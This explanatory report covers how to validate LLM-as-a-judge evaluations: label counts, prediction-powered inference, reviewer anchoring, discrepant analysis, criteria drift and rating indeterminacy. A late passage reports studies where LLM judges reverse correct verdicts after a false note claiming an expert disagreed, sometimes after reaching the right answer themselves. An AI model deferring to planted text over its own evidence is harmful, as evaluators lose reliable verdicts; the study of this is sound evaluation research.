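An R² of 0.7 is a high standard for pass-or-fail verdicts. If half the responses fail and the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, it has to agree with people on about 92% of cases to reach it. If 5% fail, it has to agree on about 98.4%. The judge in the running example has an R² of 0.27, and with 2,000 machine scores it would reduce the number of labels needed from 200 to only 150. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report give GPT-5.2 an R² on Chatbot Arena of about 0.22 for one pair of models and 0.02 for another.

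The formula also needs an estimate of R² from a pilot study, which can easily be wrong if the pilot is small. If an evaluator plans for an R² of 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 labels will be worth 126 instead of 200. The final confidence interval will still be valid if the evaluator calculates it from the new data, but it will be wider than planned.

### Choosing which cases people grade

People don't have to grade a simple random sample. Kim uses a doubly robust estimator, which allows some cases a higher chance of review than others. Every case receives a predicted human score, based on the judge's. If people grade the case, the estimator adds a correction:

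(human score − predicted score) ÷ probability of review.

Suppose an unflagged response has a predicted score of zero and a 1-in-50 chance of review, and a reviewer finds that it fails. It counts as 50 failures because it also represents 49 similar responses that no one read. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it works if either the review probabilities or the prediction model is correct. In an evaluation, the evaluator sets the probabilities, so they are always correct.

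Every case must have some chance of review, however, so the formula doesn't work when people see only flagged cases.

The best split of labels between flagged and unflagged responses may be very different from ordinary practice. In the running example, reviewing all 600 flagged responses and auditing 150 of the other 9,400 was less precise than grading 750 at random, which gave a standard error of about 0.8 points. The estimated total is most precise when the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its human scores. Here that means labeling 136 flagged and 614 unflagged responses, which lowers the standard error to about 0.6 points. Flagged responses are still more likely to be reviewed, but reviewers spend most of their time on unflagged ones.

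Kim gives a similar example with two groups of 500 cases. The judge predicts human scores well in the first group (R² of 0.8) and poorly in the second (0.3). To match the precision of 200 human labels, the design with the fewest labels uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. Another design that meets the target uses 150 and 45, 195 in total, because it puts most of the labels in the group where the judge already does well.

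The comparison overstates the value of careful allocation, since few evaluators would choose the second design. By the same formula, reviewing both groups at the same rate takes about 101 labels, so the best design saves only about 7%. Across the cases Kim examined, the saving over uniform sampling reached 12.9% when the two R² values were 0.8 and 0.1, but was just over 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

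Evaluators can also adjust how they allocate labels as results come in. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) group cases by the judge's confidence and describe a rule that sends more labels to groups whose human verdicts are less certain. Active learning, by contrast, picks cases to train a better predictor. To estimate a rate, the evaluator must still choose cases at random within each group and record each case's probability of being selected.

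Adaptive labelling also needs a stopping rule. Testing the result after each of five equal batches, and stopping as soon as it is statistically significant, raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

### The factor-of-two limit

Kim's floor is the same quantity as the limit that Dorner and colleagues derive. Unlimited machine scores reduce the number of human labels needed from n\* to n\*(1 − ρ²), so each human label can replace at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) labels used without machine scores. Dorner and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that no unbiased method can do better with pass-or-fail scores and random sampling.

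Under Theorem 6, ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is right on at least half of a model's outputs but no more often than the model succeeds. An estimate that would need 200 human labels without the judge therefore still needs at least 100 with it.

In the running example, the model fails 5% of the time and the judge is wrong on 5% of the model's outputs, so the theorem applies. The judge would be most useful if it caught every failure and all its errors were false alarms. It would then flag 10% of the outputs, and half of those would be failures. In this best case ρ² is 0.47. The judge in the example also misses some failures, which lowers ρ² to 0.27.

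The saving can be much smaller. In the case described earlier, where the judge's own answers serve as the key and the model is right wherever the judge is right, Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 1/9. For models X and Y in the earlier example, ρ² is less than 0.01, so using that judge would save less than 1% of the labels.

In their experiments, the largest possible saving in human labels stayed below a factor of two, with few exceptions. On MMLU, the exceptions occurred when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the saving came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. The researchers calculated these upper limits from measured correlations, so the savings in practice would be smaller.

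The main result held when the judge gave probabilities, which are more informative than yes-or-no verdicts. When Llama-3.1 405B scored each MMLU answer by the probability it assigned to that answer, the saving in human labels rose for every model. The saving slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama-3 70B, which is 5% less accurate than the judge, and stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

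Treating each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately made little difference either. The saving was below a factor of two in every subject when GPT-4 judged stronger models. When stronger models judged GPT-4, the saving exceeded a factor of two in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama-3.1 405B.

### Judges that are more accurate than the model

The limit doesn't apply if the judge is more accurate than the model. This is realistic because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and the judge may also have a reference answer, a search engine or a program that runs the model's code. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test, reference solutions greatly reduced GPT-4's errors as a judge.

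Dorner and colleagues accept this point. They prove that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, PPI can multiply the value of each label by up to 2/ε. A judge that is wrong half as often as the model could therefore reduce the number of labels needed by up to three-quarters. They don't separately test judges with reference answers or tools, so how many labels such judges would save in practice is an open question.

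Even a very good judge saves fewer labels as models improve. Suppose a judge is wrong on 4% of outputs, with as many missed failures as false alarms. For a model that fails 20% of the time, ρ² is 0.77 and the judge can save 77% of the labels. If the judge has the same error rate on a model that fails 5% of the time, ρ² is 0.34 and it can save only 34%, because its errors are almost as common as the model's failures.

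Reference answers also take human work because an expert has to write or check each one, though evaluators can reuse them for every later model. The reply is therefore strongest for tests with lasting answer keys and weakest for open-ended conversation.

### Testing whether a failure rate is low enough

A regulator or developer may only need to know whether a failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test for this that uses a judge:

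1. People label a small random sample, and the evaluator uses it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.
2. The evaluator converts the limit on true failures into a limit on flags: false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × limit.
3. The evaluator lowers this figure to allow for chance in both the machine scores and the estimated error rates.
4. The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share of a large set of outputs.

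Suppose the limit on failures is 10% and human reviewers find 20 failures in 400 responses. The judge catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the 380 acceptable responses. A model exactly at the limit would then have about 10.9% of its responses flagged. With 10,000 machine scores and a 5% risk of passing a bad model, the allowance for chance lowers the pass mark from 10.9% to 9.3%. A model that fails 5% of the time would have about 6.5% flagged and would normally pass.

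Using the judge doesn't always make the test more powerful than one based on human labels alone, and Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when it does. For a model that fails 5% of the time and a limit of 10%, a judge that catches 90% of failures just meets the condition if it wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses. If it wrongly flags 3%, the test on human labels alone is more powerful. In their experiments, tests based on PPI usually had more power than their new test, which has the advantage of showing how the judge's errors affect the result.

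The paper's abstract describes a finite-sample guarantee on false passes, but the theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. The paper warns that its approximation may be poor with very few labels or rare failures. An exact test on human labels, such as the one behind the rule of three, avoids this problem.

### Savings beyond unbiased methods

The factor-of-two limit applies to unbiased methods, so accepting a small bias might save more labels. Shen and colleagues introduce such a bias by restricting the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. If the judge caught 6 of 10 human-labelled failures, its true sensitivity could still be far from 60%. Their method allows only values in the middle 75% of the probability distribution for sensitivity, roughly 42% to 74% here, and then finds the failure rate that best fits all the data.

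This lowered the mean squared error, which combines bias and chance error, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that do not divide cases into groups. A version that also grouped cases by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were few. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels, which is useful, but human labels are still needed.

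Machine data alone cannot reveal some biases at all. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that compare answers in pairs and tend to favour elaborate ones. A common remedy is to fit a statistical model in which the judge's preference depends on

quality + c × elaborateness,

and then subtract the second part. But if an elaborate answer keeps winning, it may be better, or the judge may like elaboration. Raising c and lowering the quality of every elaborate answer by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged.

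No number of comparisons can determine the value of c. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change that. The corrected ranking depends on the assumption that quality and elaborateness are unrelated. In tests, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between the two passed a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60.

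Trusted labels can show whether the correction helps. With at least 10 items of known quality, a check by Xu and colleagues never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, but those decisions overlap so much that the true rate of harmful approvals could be as high as 6%. Evaluators can also separate the effect of elaborateness from that of content without human labels, by showing the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same content. This comparison would not reveal a factual error that the judge fails to notice.

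### What raises the number

Estimating a failure rate takes more human labels when failures are rare. To estimate the rate to within half its value without a judge, people must grade about 290 responses if 5% fail, 1,500 if 1% fail and 15,000 if 0.1% fail. The judge also helps less when failures are rare. If the judge in the running example keeps its sensitivity and specificity but only 1% of responses fail, ρ² drops from 0.27 to 0.09 because false alarms greatly outnumber real failures.

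An evaluator who wants the same margin of error in each of ten languages needs ten times as many labels. To be 95% confident that all ten intervals hold at once, the evaluator needs roughly double that number. The judge may also be much worse in some languages, so an R² from the full dataset is a poor guide to how many labels the judge saves in each one.

When two models are compared, the uncertainty in both scores affects the difference between them. With separate samples, each model needs twice as many labels for the difference to have the same margin of error as a single score. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number of labels needed, because some questions are hard for both.

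Fiedler points out that when a judge's developer releases a new version, the evaluator can run it on the responses humans have already labelled and needs no new labels. The evaluator must also rerun it on the large unlabelled set, because scores from the two versions have different biases. When the evaluated model changes, PPI++ requires human labels for the new model's outputs. New kinds of questions or users also require new labels, even if neither model changes.

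A small monthly sample may not reveal that a judge has become worse. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 40%, reviewers would need to find about 38 true failures. At a 5% failure rate, that means grading about 760 randomly chosen responses.

**Choosing a judge on the same labels used to test it tends to inflate its score.** Suppose 20 judges each agree with people 85% of the time and make independent errors. On a test of 100 labels, the best of them will score about 91% by luck. The same thing happens when an engineer tries 20 prompts. Feng and colleagues therefore advise using separate labels to choose the judge. An evaluator who has to reuse the test labels can test each judge at a stricter error level, such as 1% for each of five judges to keep the overall risk at 5%.

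### Labels needed for different purposes

The figures below assume random sampling and reliable reviewers. Figures that use a judge also assume 10,000 machine scores. "Example judge" means the judge in the running example.

| Purpose | Labels if people work alone | Labels with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a failure rate near 5% to within 3 points | 203 | 149 with the example judge, 62 if R² is 0.7 |
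| Estimate a failure rate near 5% to within 1 point | 1,825 | 1,398 with the example judge, 628 if R² is 0.7 |
| Estimate a failure rate near 1% to within half a point | 1,522 | 1,406 with the example judge |
| Show that a failure rate is below 1% | 299, if none of them fails | No saving with this exact test |
| Compare two models that each fail about 5% of the time, to within 3 points | 406 per model | At least 203 per model if the judge is no more accurate than either |
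| Report ten groups to within 3 points each, with all ten intervals holding at once | 4,160 | Depends on R² in each group |
| Set a confidence threshold for accepting verdicts | Not applicable | 500 in Jung and colleagues' tests |
| Decide whether a judge may replace one annotator | Not applicable | About 100 items, each with at least three human labels |
| Evaluate a new model with the same judge | A new sample | A new sample for PPI++, or none for Rogan–Gladen if the judge's error rates are unchanged |
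| Evaluate the same model with a new judge | Not applicable | No new labels, but the new judge must grade both sets |

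## How reliable are humans who review a judge's verdicts?

Reviewers who see a judge's verdict before forming their own tend to move towards it, so their review adds less independent information than it appears to. It may add nothing if they know less than the judge about the cases. Hiding the verdict helps, but this is difficult when reviewers know that the judge flagged every case in the queue.

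### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is people's tendency to rely too heavily on the first value or suggestion they see. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

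A reviewer who reads the judge's verdict first is exposed to anchoring and to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated decisions. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) calls the result a rubber-stamp effect, in which people under time pressure believe the AI instead of checking it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts automation bias with algorithmic aversion, a distrust of machine decisions that often grows after people see a machine make mistakes.

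### Labelling with and without a model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this shift in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, and chose from 20 labels for the themes in each. Five people labelled each excerpt without help. Other groups of five saw GPT-4's labels while labelling the same excerpts, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted.

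| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the human majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when GPT-4 misses a label that people applied or applies one that they did not. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the human labels changed. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose just as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people had seen its suggestions.

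The suggestions also changed what a social scientist would conclude from the excerpts. Without them, the majority found 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data. With GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, the majority found 19.

The task was subjective, so the experiment cannot show whether the labels became worse. GPT-4's suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had overlooked. But labels that depend this much on GPT-4 are not an independent test of it. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that experts might resist the suggestions better than crowd workers do.

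Anchored labels can bias a statistical correction too. In the running example, the judge reports a failure rate of 6% when the true rate is 5%. If reviewers adopt half of the judge's wrong verdicts of each kind, their labels will show a failure rate of 5.5%, and so will the estimate from prediction-powered inference. Collecting more labels in the same way would narrow the confidence interval around 5.5% without correcting the error.

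### Does human review improve accuracy?

Experiments using questions with known answers can show whether reviewers correct the model or just agree with it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and reported results for 122 of them. People answering alone were right 28.4% of the time. When they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%.

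Most of this improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The reviewers therefore ended up about as accurate as the model they were checking.

An earlier Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. People and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the human majority on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on only 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers used the same sentences to choose one of the best confidence thresholds, so this gain may be slightly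 overstated.

Expertise probably explains much of the difference between the studies. An ordinary person with a search engine can check many factual claims, but Xu and colleagues' questions included graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the human majority scored 12.5% and GPT-5-mini 19.3%. Sending a doubtful case to a person who is less accurate than the judge makes the results worse, even if that person works carefully and never sees the judge's answer.

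In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another on 93% of labels for texts where LLMs mostly agreed, but on only 60% where LLMs disagreed. Crowd workers' agreement was relatively low on both kinds of text. Flagged cases are therefore likely to need more than one expert. The lower human agreement on Jung and colleagues' undecided cases also suggests this.

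### Which errors survive review

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Every participant saw the suggested figures, so the experiment cannot measure how much the suggestions changed people's answers, but it shows which errors people caught.

People corrected misspelled or invented numbers 82% of the time and numbers taken from the wrong year or category about 77% of the time. When the number was in the right place but didn't fit a definition in the instructions, they corrected it only 31% of the time. LLM judges often make this last kind of mistake. A judge may quote the response accurately in its explanation but misapply the grading criteria.

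Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones, but made fewer false corrections. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. A pipeline that asks reviewers for a written reason only when they overrule the judge could likewise lead them to overrule it less often, even when it is wrong, so it is safer to ask for a reason either way.

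A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. Showing participants three obviously wrong suggestions at the start also had no clear effect on how vigilant they were afterwards. Participants who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did.

### Rare failures, practice and fatigue

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists have studied this prevalence effect mainly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Grading text is a different task, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

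Flagging makes failures common in the review queue. In the running example, 5% of all responses fail, but 50% of the flagged ones do. People who review only flagged responses should therefore miss fewer failures than people who read everything, but expecting failures may also make them reject more acceptable responses.

The audit sample has the opposite problem. An audit of 150 unflagged responses would contain only about three failures, so auditors are most likely to overlook failures there. Each failure in the sample represents about 63 responses, so missing one would lower the estimated overall failure rate from 4.9% to 4.3%.

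Mixing the two piles reduces this problem. If people review the 600 flagged responses and the 150 audited ones in random order, about 40% of the queue will be failures. Reviewers also can no longer infer the judge's verdict on a case from its presence in the queue. The evaluator must keep a record, hidden from reviewers, of which pile each case came from to estimate the overall failure rate.

Reviewers may tire, but these experiments provide little direct evidence of it. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, but they could have sped up from practice as easily as from tiredness. Time spent on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. But in a model that also accounted for age, attitudes and other factors, slower reviewers were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they made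 more false corrections.

Practice also changes how much help reviewers need. In the DeepMind study, assistance that helped inexperienced raters stopped helping as they improved, and assistance that pointed towards an answer became harmful. A review procedure that works in a pilot may therefore need retesting after a few months.

### Discrepant analysis

Even labels that people assign without seeing the judge's verdict can lose some independence if researchers later revise them. In discrepant analysis, a method from diagnostic testing, researchers compare a new test with an imperfect older one and retest only the samples on which the two disagree. Retesting can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but it cannot reveal samples on which the tests agreed and were both wrong, so measured agreement can rise but hardly ever fall.

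Suppose a judge and a person each grade 1,000 responses as pass or fail, and each makes 100 errors, independently of the other. They disagree on 180 responses and make the same mistake on 10.

| How a reviewer settles the 180 disagreements | Agreement with the judge | Final labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the original labels | 82% | 90% |
| Correctly every time | 91% | 99% |
| By tossing a coin | 91% | 90% |
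| Always in the judge's favour | 100% | 90% |

Careful re-examination makes the labels almost perfect and raises the agreement rate from 82% to 91%, much closer to the judge's true accuracy of 90%. But settling the disagreements by coin toss would produce the same rate, so a high rate after re-examination does not show that anyone resolved them well. Shared errors also inflate the rate. If the judge and the person had made the same mistake on 60 responses instead of 10, agreement after perfect re-examination would be 96%, six points above the judge's accuracy.

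In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) used this procedure to validate a judge of code hallucination, which includes writing code for software packages that do not exist. They labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then resolved every disagreement by re-examining the response and the grading rules. The judge agreed with the resulting labels on 94% of responses, with a kappa of 0.91.

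The second look probably made these labels more accurate. Each impossible request came with a note explaining why no one could satisfy it, so the researchers could check their labels against the note. Eight disagreements with the judge remained, so they did not simply adopt its verdicts. Their published results use the human labels for these 138 responses.

The kappa of 0.91 is still a weaker test of the judge than a kappa against the original labels would be. If 20 labels had initially differed from the judge's and the researchers had then changed 12 of them, agreement would have risen from 86% to 94%. Reporting agreement before and after re-examination would show how much re-examination raised it. Re-examining a random sample of the agreements as well could reveal mistakes shared by the judge and the original labels, especially if the reviewer did not know which cases were in dispute.

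Dasu and colleagues also labelled 30 responses for where in the code each hallucination would show up. They did this without seeing the judge's labels, which makes the comparison cleaner, and agreed with the judge on 29. With only 30 cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 83% to nearly 100%.

### Ways to keep a review independent

The simplest protection is to have people label each case before they see what the judge decided. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters did not know the judge's scores, which model had helped produce each text, or what the participants had been told about the model. Reviewers can still get a model's help afterwards. Annotators for *SciPaths* (2026), a dataset about how scientific discoveries build on earlier work, first drafted their own answers and then consulted an LLM. In a pilot, pairs of annotators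 agreed about equally often with and without this help.

Blind labelling may take little extra time, since Schroeder and colleagues' annotators were no faster when they saw suggestions, though they also had to answer a question about the suggestions' quality, which may have slowed them down. Some projects still abandon it. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked an LLM's emotion labels on 40 texts and agreed with it 70–80% of the time. They then tried labelling without seeing its answers, but went back to correcting displayed labels for the next 160 texts. Agreement on those texts does not show which labels the annotators would have chosen by themselves.

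Reviewers can also receive evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance and found that the AI's labels, explanations and confidence made people rely on it too much. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with those of people who had this evidence raised accuracy from 89.3% with unaided reviewers to 91.3%, though the benefit faded with practice.

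A second reviewer can catch slips by the first. Commonly, two people grade each case separately and a third settles their disagreements. This gives the same verdict as a majority vote of all three but takes fewer reviews, an average of 2.3 per case in the earlier example, where each person is right 80% of the time. That example assumed independent errors, but reviewers' errors overlap in practice. Individual raters in the DeepMind study were right 75.1% of the time, so a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent. The actual majority, from an average of 5.5 ratings, was right 80.6% of the time. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, collects three blind reviews and one unblinded review by the task's author for each of 45 solutions, so researchers can compare how much the judge deviates from people with how much people deviate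 from each other.

Planted cases with known answers can measure how often a reviewer misses failures, provided the failures are realistic. Schroeder and colleagues included two easy check questions in each batch of 20 excerpts. People failed 11.6% of these checks. The failure rate did not differ significantly between people who saw suggestions and people who didn't, even though the suggestions strongly changed people's other labels. Easy checks detect inattention but not anchoring to suggestions. To detect anchoring, an evaluator could show a plausible but wrong verdict and count how often people accept it. This takes many cases, because a reviewer who misses 4 of 20 planted failures could have a true miss rate from about 6% to 44%.

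Dietz proposes a different role for people, in which experts write the criteria and the LLM only checks whether each response meets them. An expert reads system responses in random order with the systems' names hidden, highlights important information or writes notes, and decides whether a good response must, should or must not contain it. The LLM turns each note into a precise question, called a nugget, which the expert can edit. The LLM then searches all the responses for matching passages, so the expert can see whether the question is too broad or too narrow.

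In Dietz's example, an expert notes that the popularity of avocados has led to more crime in Mexico. The LLM can phrase this as a question and find responses that answer it, but it cannot decide that crime is relevant. People can check each match between a question and a response separately, which is easier than deciding whether an overall score of 7 should have been a 6.

The proposal is a prototype, and Dietz does not report a user study. The LLM can still make matching errors, so people need to check a sample of its matches, including passages where it found none. An expert may also forget an important nugget, and then responses that omit it are not penalized. In the last stage, experts can change the weights after seeing how the systems rank, which could let their expectations influence the results again. The method suits reports and factual answers better than qualities such as tone,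 which are hard to break into separate pieces of information.

### When a second model is the reviewer

Replacing the human reviewer with another LLM does not avoid anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave eight models the same 20 texts to score from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying the text was a revision and had previously received a low score. The earlier score was random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note, by 0.71 points on average for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

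The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on business messages that people had labelled. On 222 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 21.6% of the time without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% of the time when the prompt included it. The researchers then supplied a false label for messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, and GPT-4.1 switched to it in 17 of the 167 cases it had otherwise got right. The prompts with labels also contained other details about earlier attempts, so the label may not account for the whole effect.

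Even judges with access to evidence can be swayed by a false report of an expert's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. A single false note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In about 70% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

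A one-line warning not to trust earlier verdicts reduced the share of its correct verdicts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed from 18% to 5%, and the share of its wrong verdicts that it reversed from 30% to 12%. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, a contrary note on every case would lower accuracy to about 72% without the warning and 78% with it. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests, a similar warning prevented the loss of accuracy on the business messages but did not reduce the shift in numerical scores. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the second model's prompt avoids the problem without a warning.

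## Is it circular to check a judge against human labels?

Checking an LLM judge against human labels isn't circular if people assign the labels without seeing the judge's verdicts, but the check is only as reliable as the labels. People make mistakes, and a judge may make the same ones. People also change their criteria while grading, and some cases have more than one defensible verdict. Evaluators can reduce these problems by adding checks that fail for different reasons, such as running code or planting known errors.

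### Who validates the people?

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that LLM judges have the same weaknesses as the models they grade, so people have to check them. The same argument seems to apply to the people, who would need a second group to check them, then a third to check the second, and so on without end.

An imperfect standard can still be useful, so this regress doesn't rule out checking a judge against human labels. Suppose the human labels are wrong on 5% of pass-or-fail cases and the judge agrees with the labels on 90% of them. The judge's true accuracy is then between 85% and 95%. It is 85% if the judge repeated every wrong label, and 95% if it gave the right verdict wherever a label was wrong.

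Someone still has to measure the labels' 5% error rate. Suppose a slower, more careful review disagrees with 5% of the labels and is itself wrong on at most 1% of cases. The labels could then be wrong on as many as 6% of cases, which widens the range for the judge to 84–96%. Each layer of review adds its own error, but this regress matters little while each layer is much more accurate than the one below it. It matters more when nobody can estimate the top layer's error rate, which is common for qualities such as helpfulness or tone.

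Shankar and colleagues accept that people can never validate a judge completely. That would mean grading every output, which is the work the judge is supposed to save.

### Mistakes that people and judges share

Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses truly fail, but 80 of these are so confident and well written that both the judge and the human graders pass them. If both grade the other 920 correctly, they agree on every case and kappa is 1. Both report a failure rate of 12%, although the true rate is 20%.

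More labels of the same kind would not help. Prediction-powered inference would find no difference between the judge's scores and people's, so it would also give 12%, with a narrow confidence interval. AltRA-Test cannot detect shared errors either, as its developers admit.

LLM judges and human labelers could plausibly make the same errors, because developers train many LLMs to give answers that people prefer. A judge trained this way may learn what impresses people as well as what is correct. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Chen and colleagues that features unrelated to quality can sway both people and LLM judges. But the circularity objection requires that the same features mislead both on the same cases, which this finding alone does not show.

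Human reviewers do not share every weakness of LLM judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports that LLM judges gave too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that matter when the code runs. Wahi could measure this leniency only on code that also had human scores. If the human reviewers had also trusted the tidy code, the comparison would not have revealed the problem.

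### Criteria that change during grading

Comparing a judge with human labels also assumes that people know what they are looking for. Shankar and colleagues asked nine practitioners with experience building LLM products to try EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria and writes several candidate checks for each one, either as code or as prompts for an LLM judge. EvalGen then keeps the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

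The participants had up to 40 minutes to work with GPT-3.5-Turbo's output on 100 tweets. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other named things in each tweet and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of them also twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

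Two participants graded five to ten outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. But grading first did not stop people from refining their criteria later, and some changed earlier grades.

People also used the same words for different rules. One participant did not want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same code, which looked for the # symbol and so matched only the second person's grades. The nine participants rated how well the checks matched their grades at an average of 3.8 out of 7.

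Criteria drift can make a good judge look worse than it is. Suppose a person grades 200 outputs and relaxes a rule after the first 80, and the old and new rules lead to different verdicts on 15% of outputs. A judge that applies the new rule perfectly will agree with only 94% of the labels, because 12 of the first 80 would be different under the new rule. Regrading those 80 outputs under the new rule solves the problem.

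Regrading is not enough if the standard depends on the model. The two participants who moved from "all" to "most" adapted their rule to what GPT-3.5-Turbo produced, and they might have kept the stricter rule if they had started with a better model. If people grade one model in March and another in June, part of the difference between the scores may come from a change in the graders' standards. It is safer to mix both models' outputs in random order and grade them with the same written criteria.

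Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time. They compare grading to the law, where new cases keep raising new questions. Their study was too short to test this, and only three participants began a second round with the tool. They also compare the graders to teachers who update a rubric as they see more assignments. This comparison is more encouraging, because a teacher who changes the rubric halfway through can regrade the earlier work and apply one standard to the whole class.

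### Cases with more than one defensible verdict

Even with fixed criteria, one person may find two verdicts reasonable. For example, a comment may be toxic under one reading of the instructions and acceptable under another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks still require a single label, which can lead evaluators to select the wrong judge.

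In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, 80 have a clear answer and 20 could reasonably get either label. When forced to choose, the human raters call all 20 "not toxic".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 80 clear comments | 10 | 0 |
| Label given to the 20 unclear comments | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Agreement with people's single labels | 90% | 80% |
| Verdicts that are defensible | 90% | 100% |

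Judge A has the higher agreement rate, although Judge B never gives an indefensible verdict. Judge A gains 20 points only because it resolves unclear comments the same way the raters do.

Guerdan and colleagues propose that raters mark every label that could reasonably apply. The person who uses the judge can then decide what to do with unclear cases. A content moderator might want to remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, whichever label the raters would have chosen if they could pick only one.

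Evaluators cannot work out these fuller answers from single labels. Suppose 55% of raters call a comment toxic and 45% call it not toxic. Every rater may have thought only one label was reasonable. Or 40% may have accepted only "toxic" and 30% only "not toxic", while the other 30% accepted both and split evenly when forced to choose. The single labels are the same in both cases, but 55% of raters accept "toxic" in the first and 70% in the second. The paper proves that single labels can reveal the fuller answers only if the options cover every combination of labels a rater might find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both labels are reasonable.

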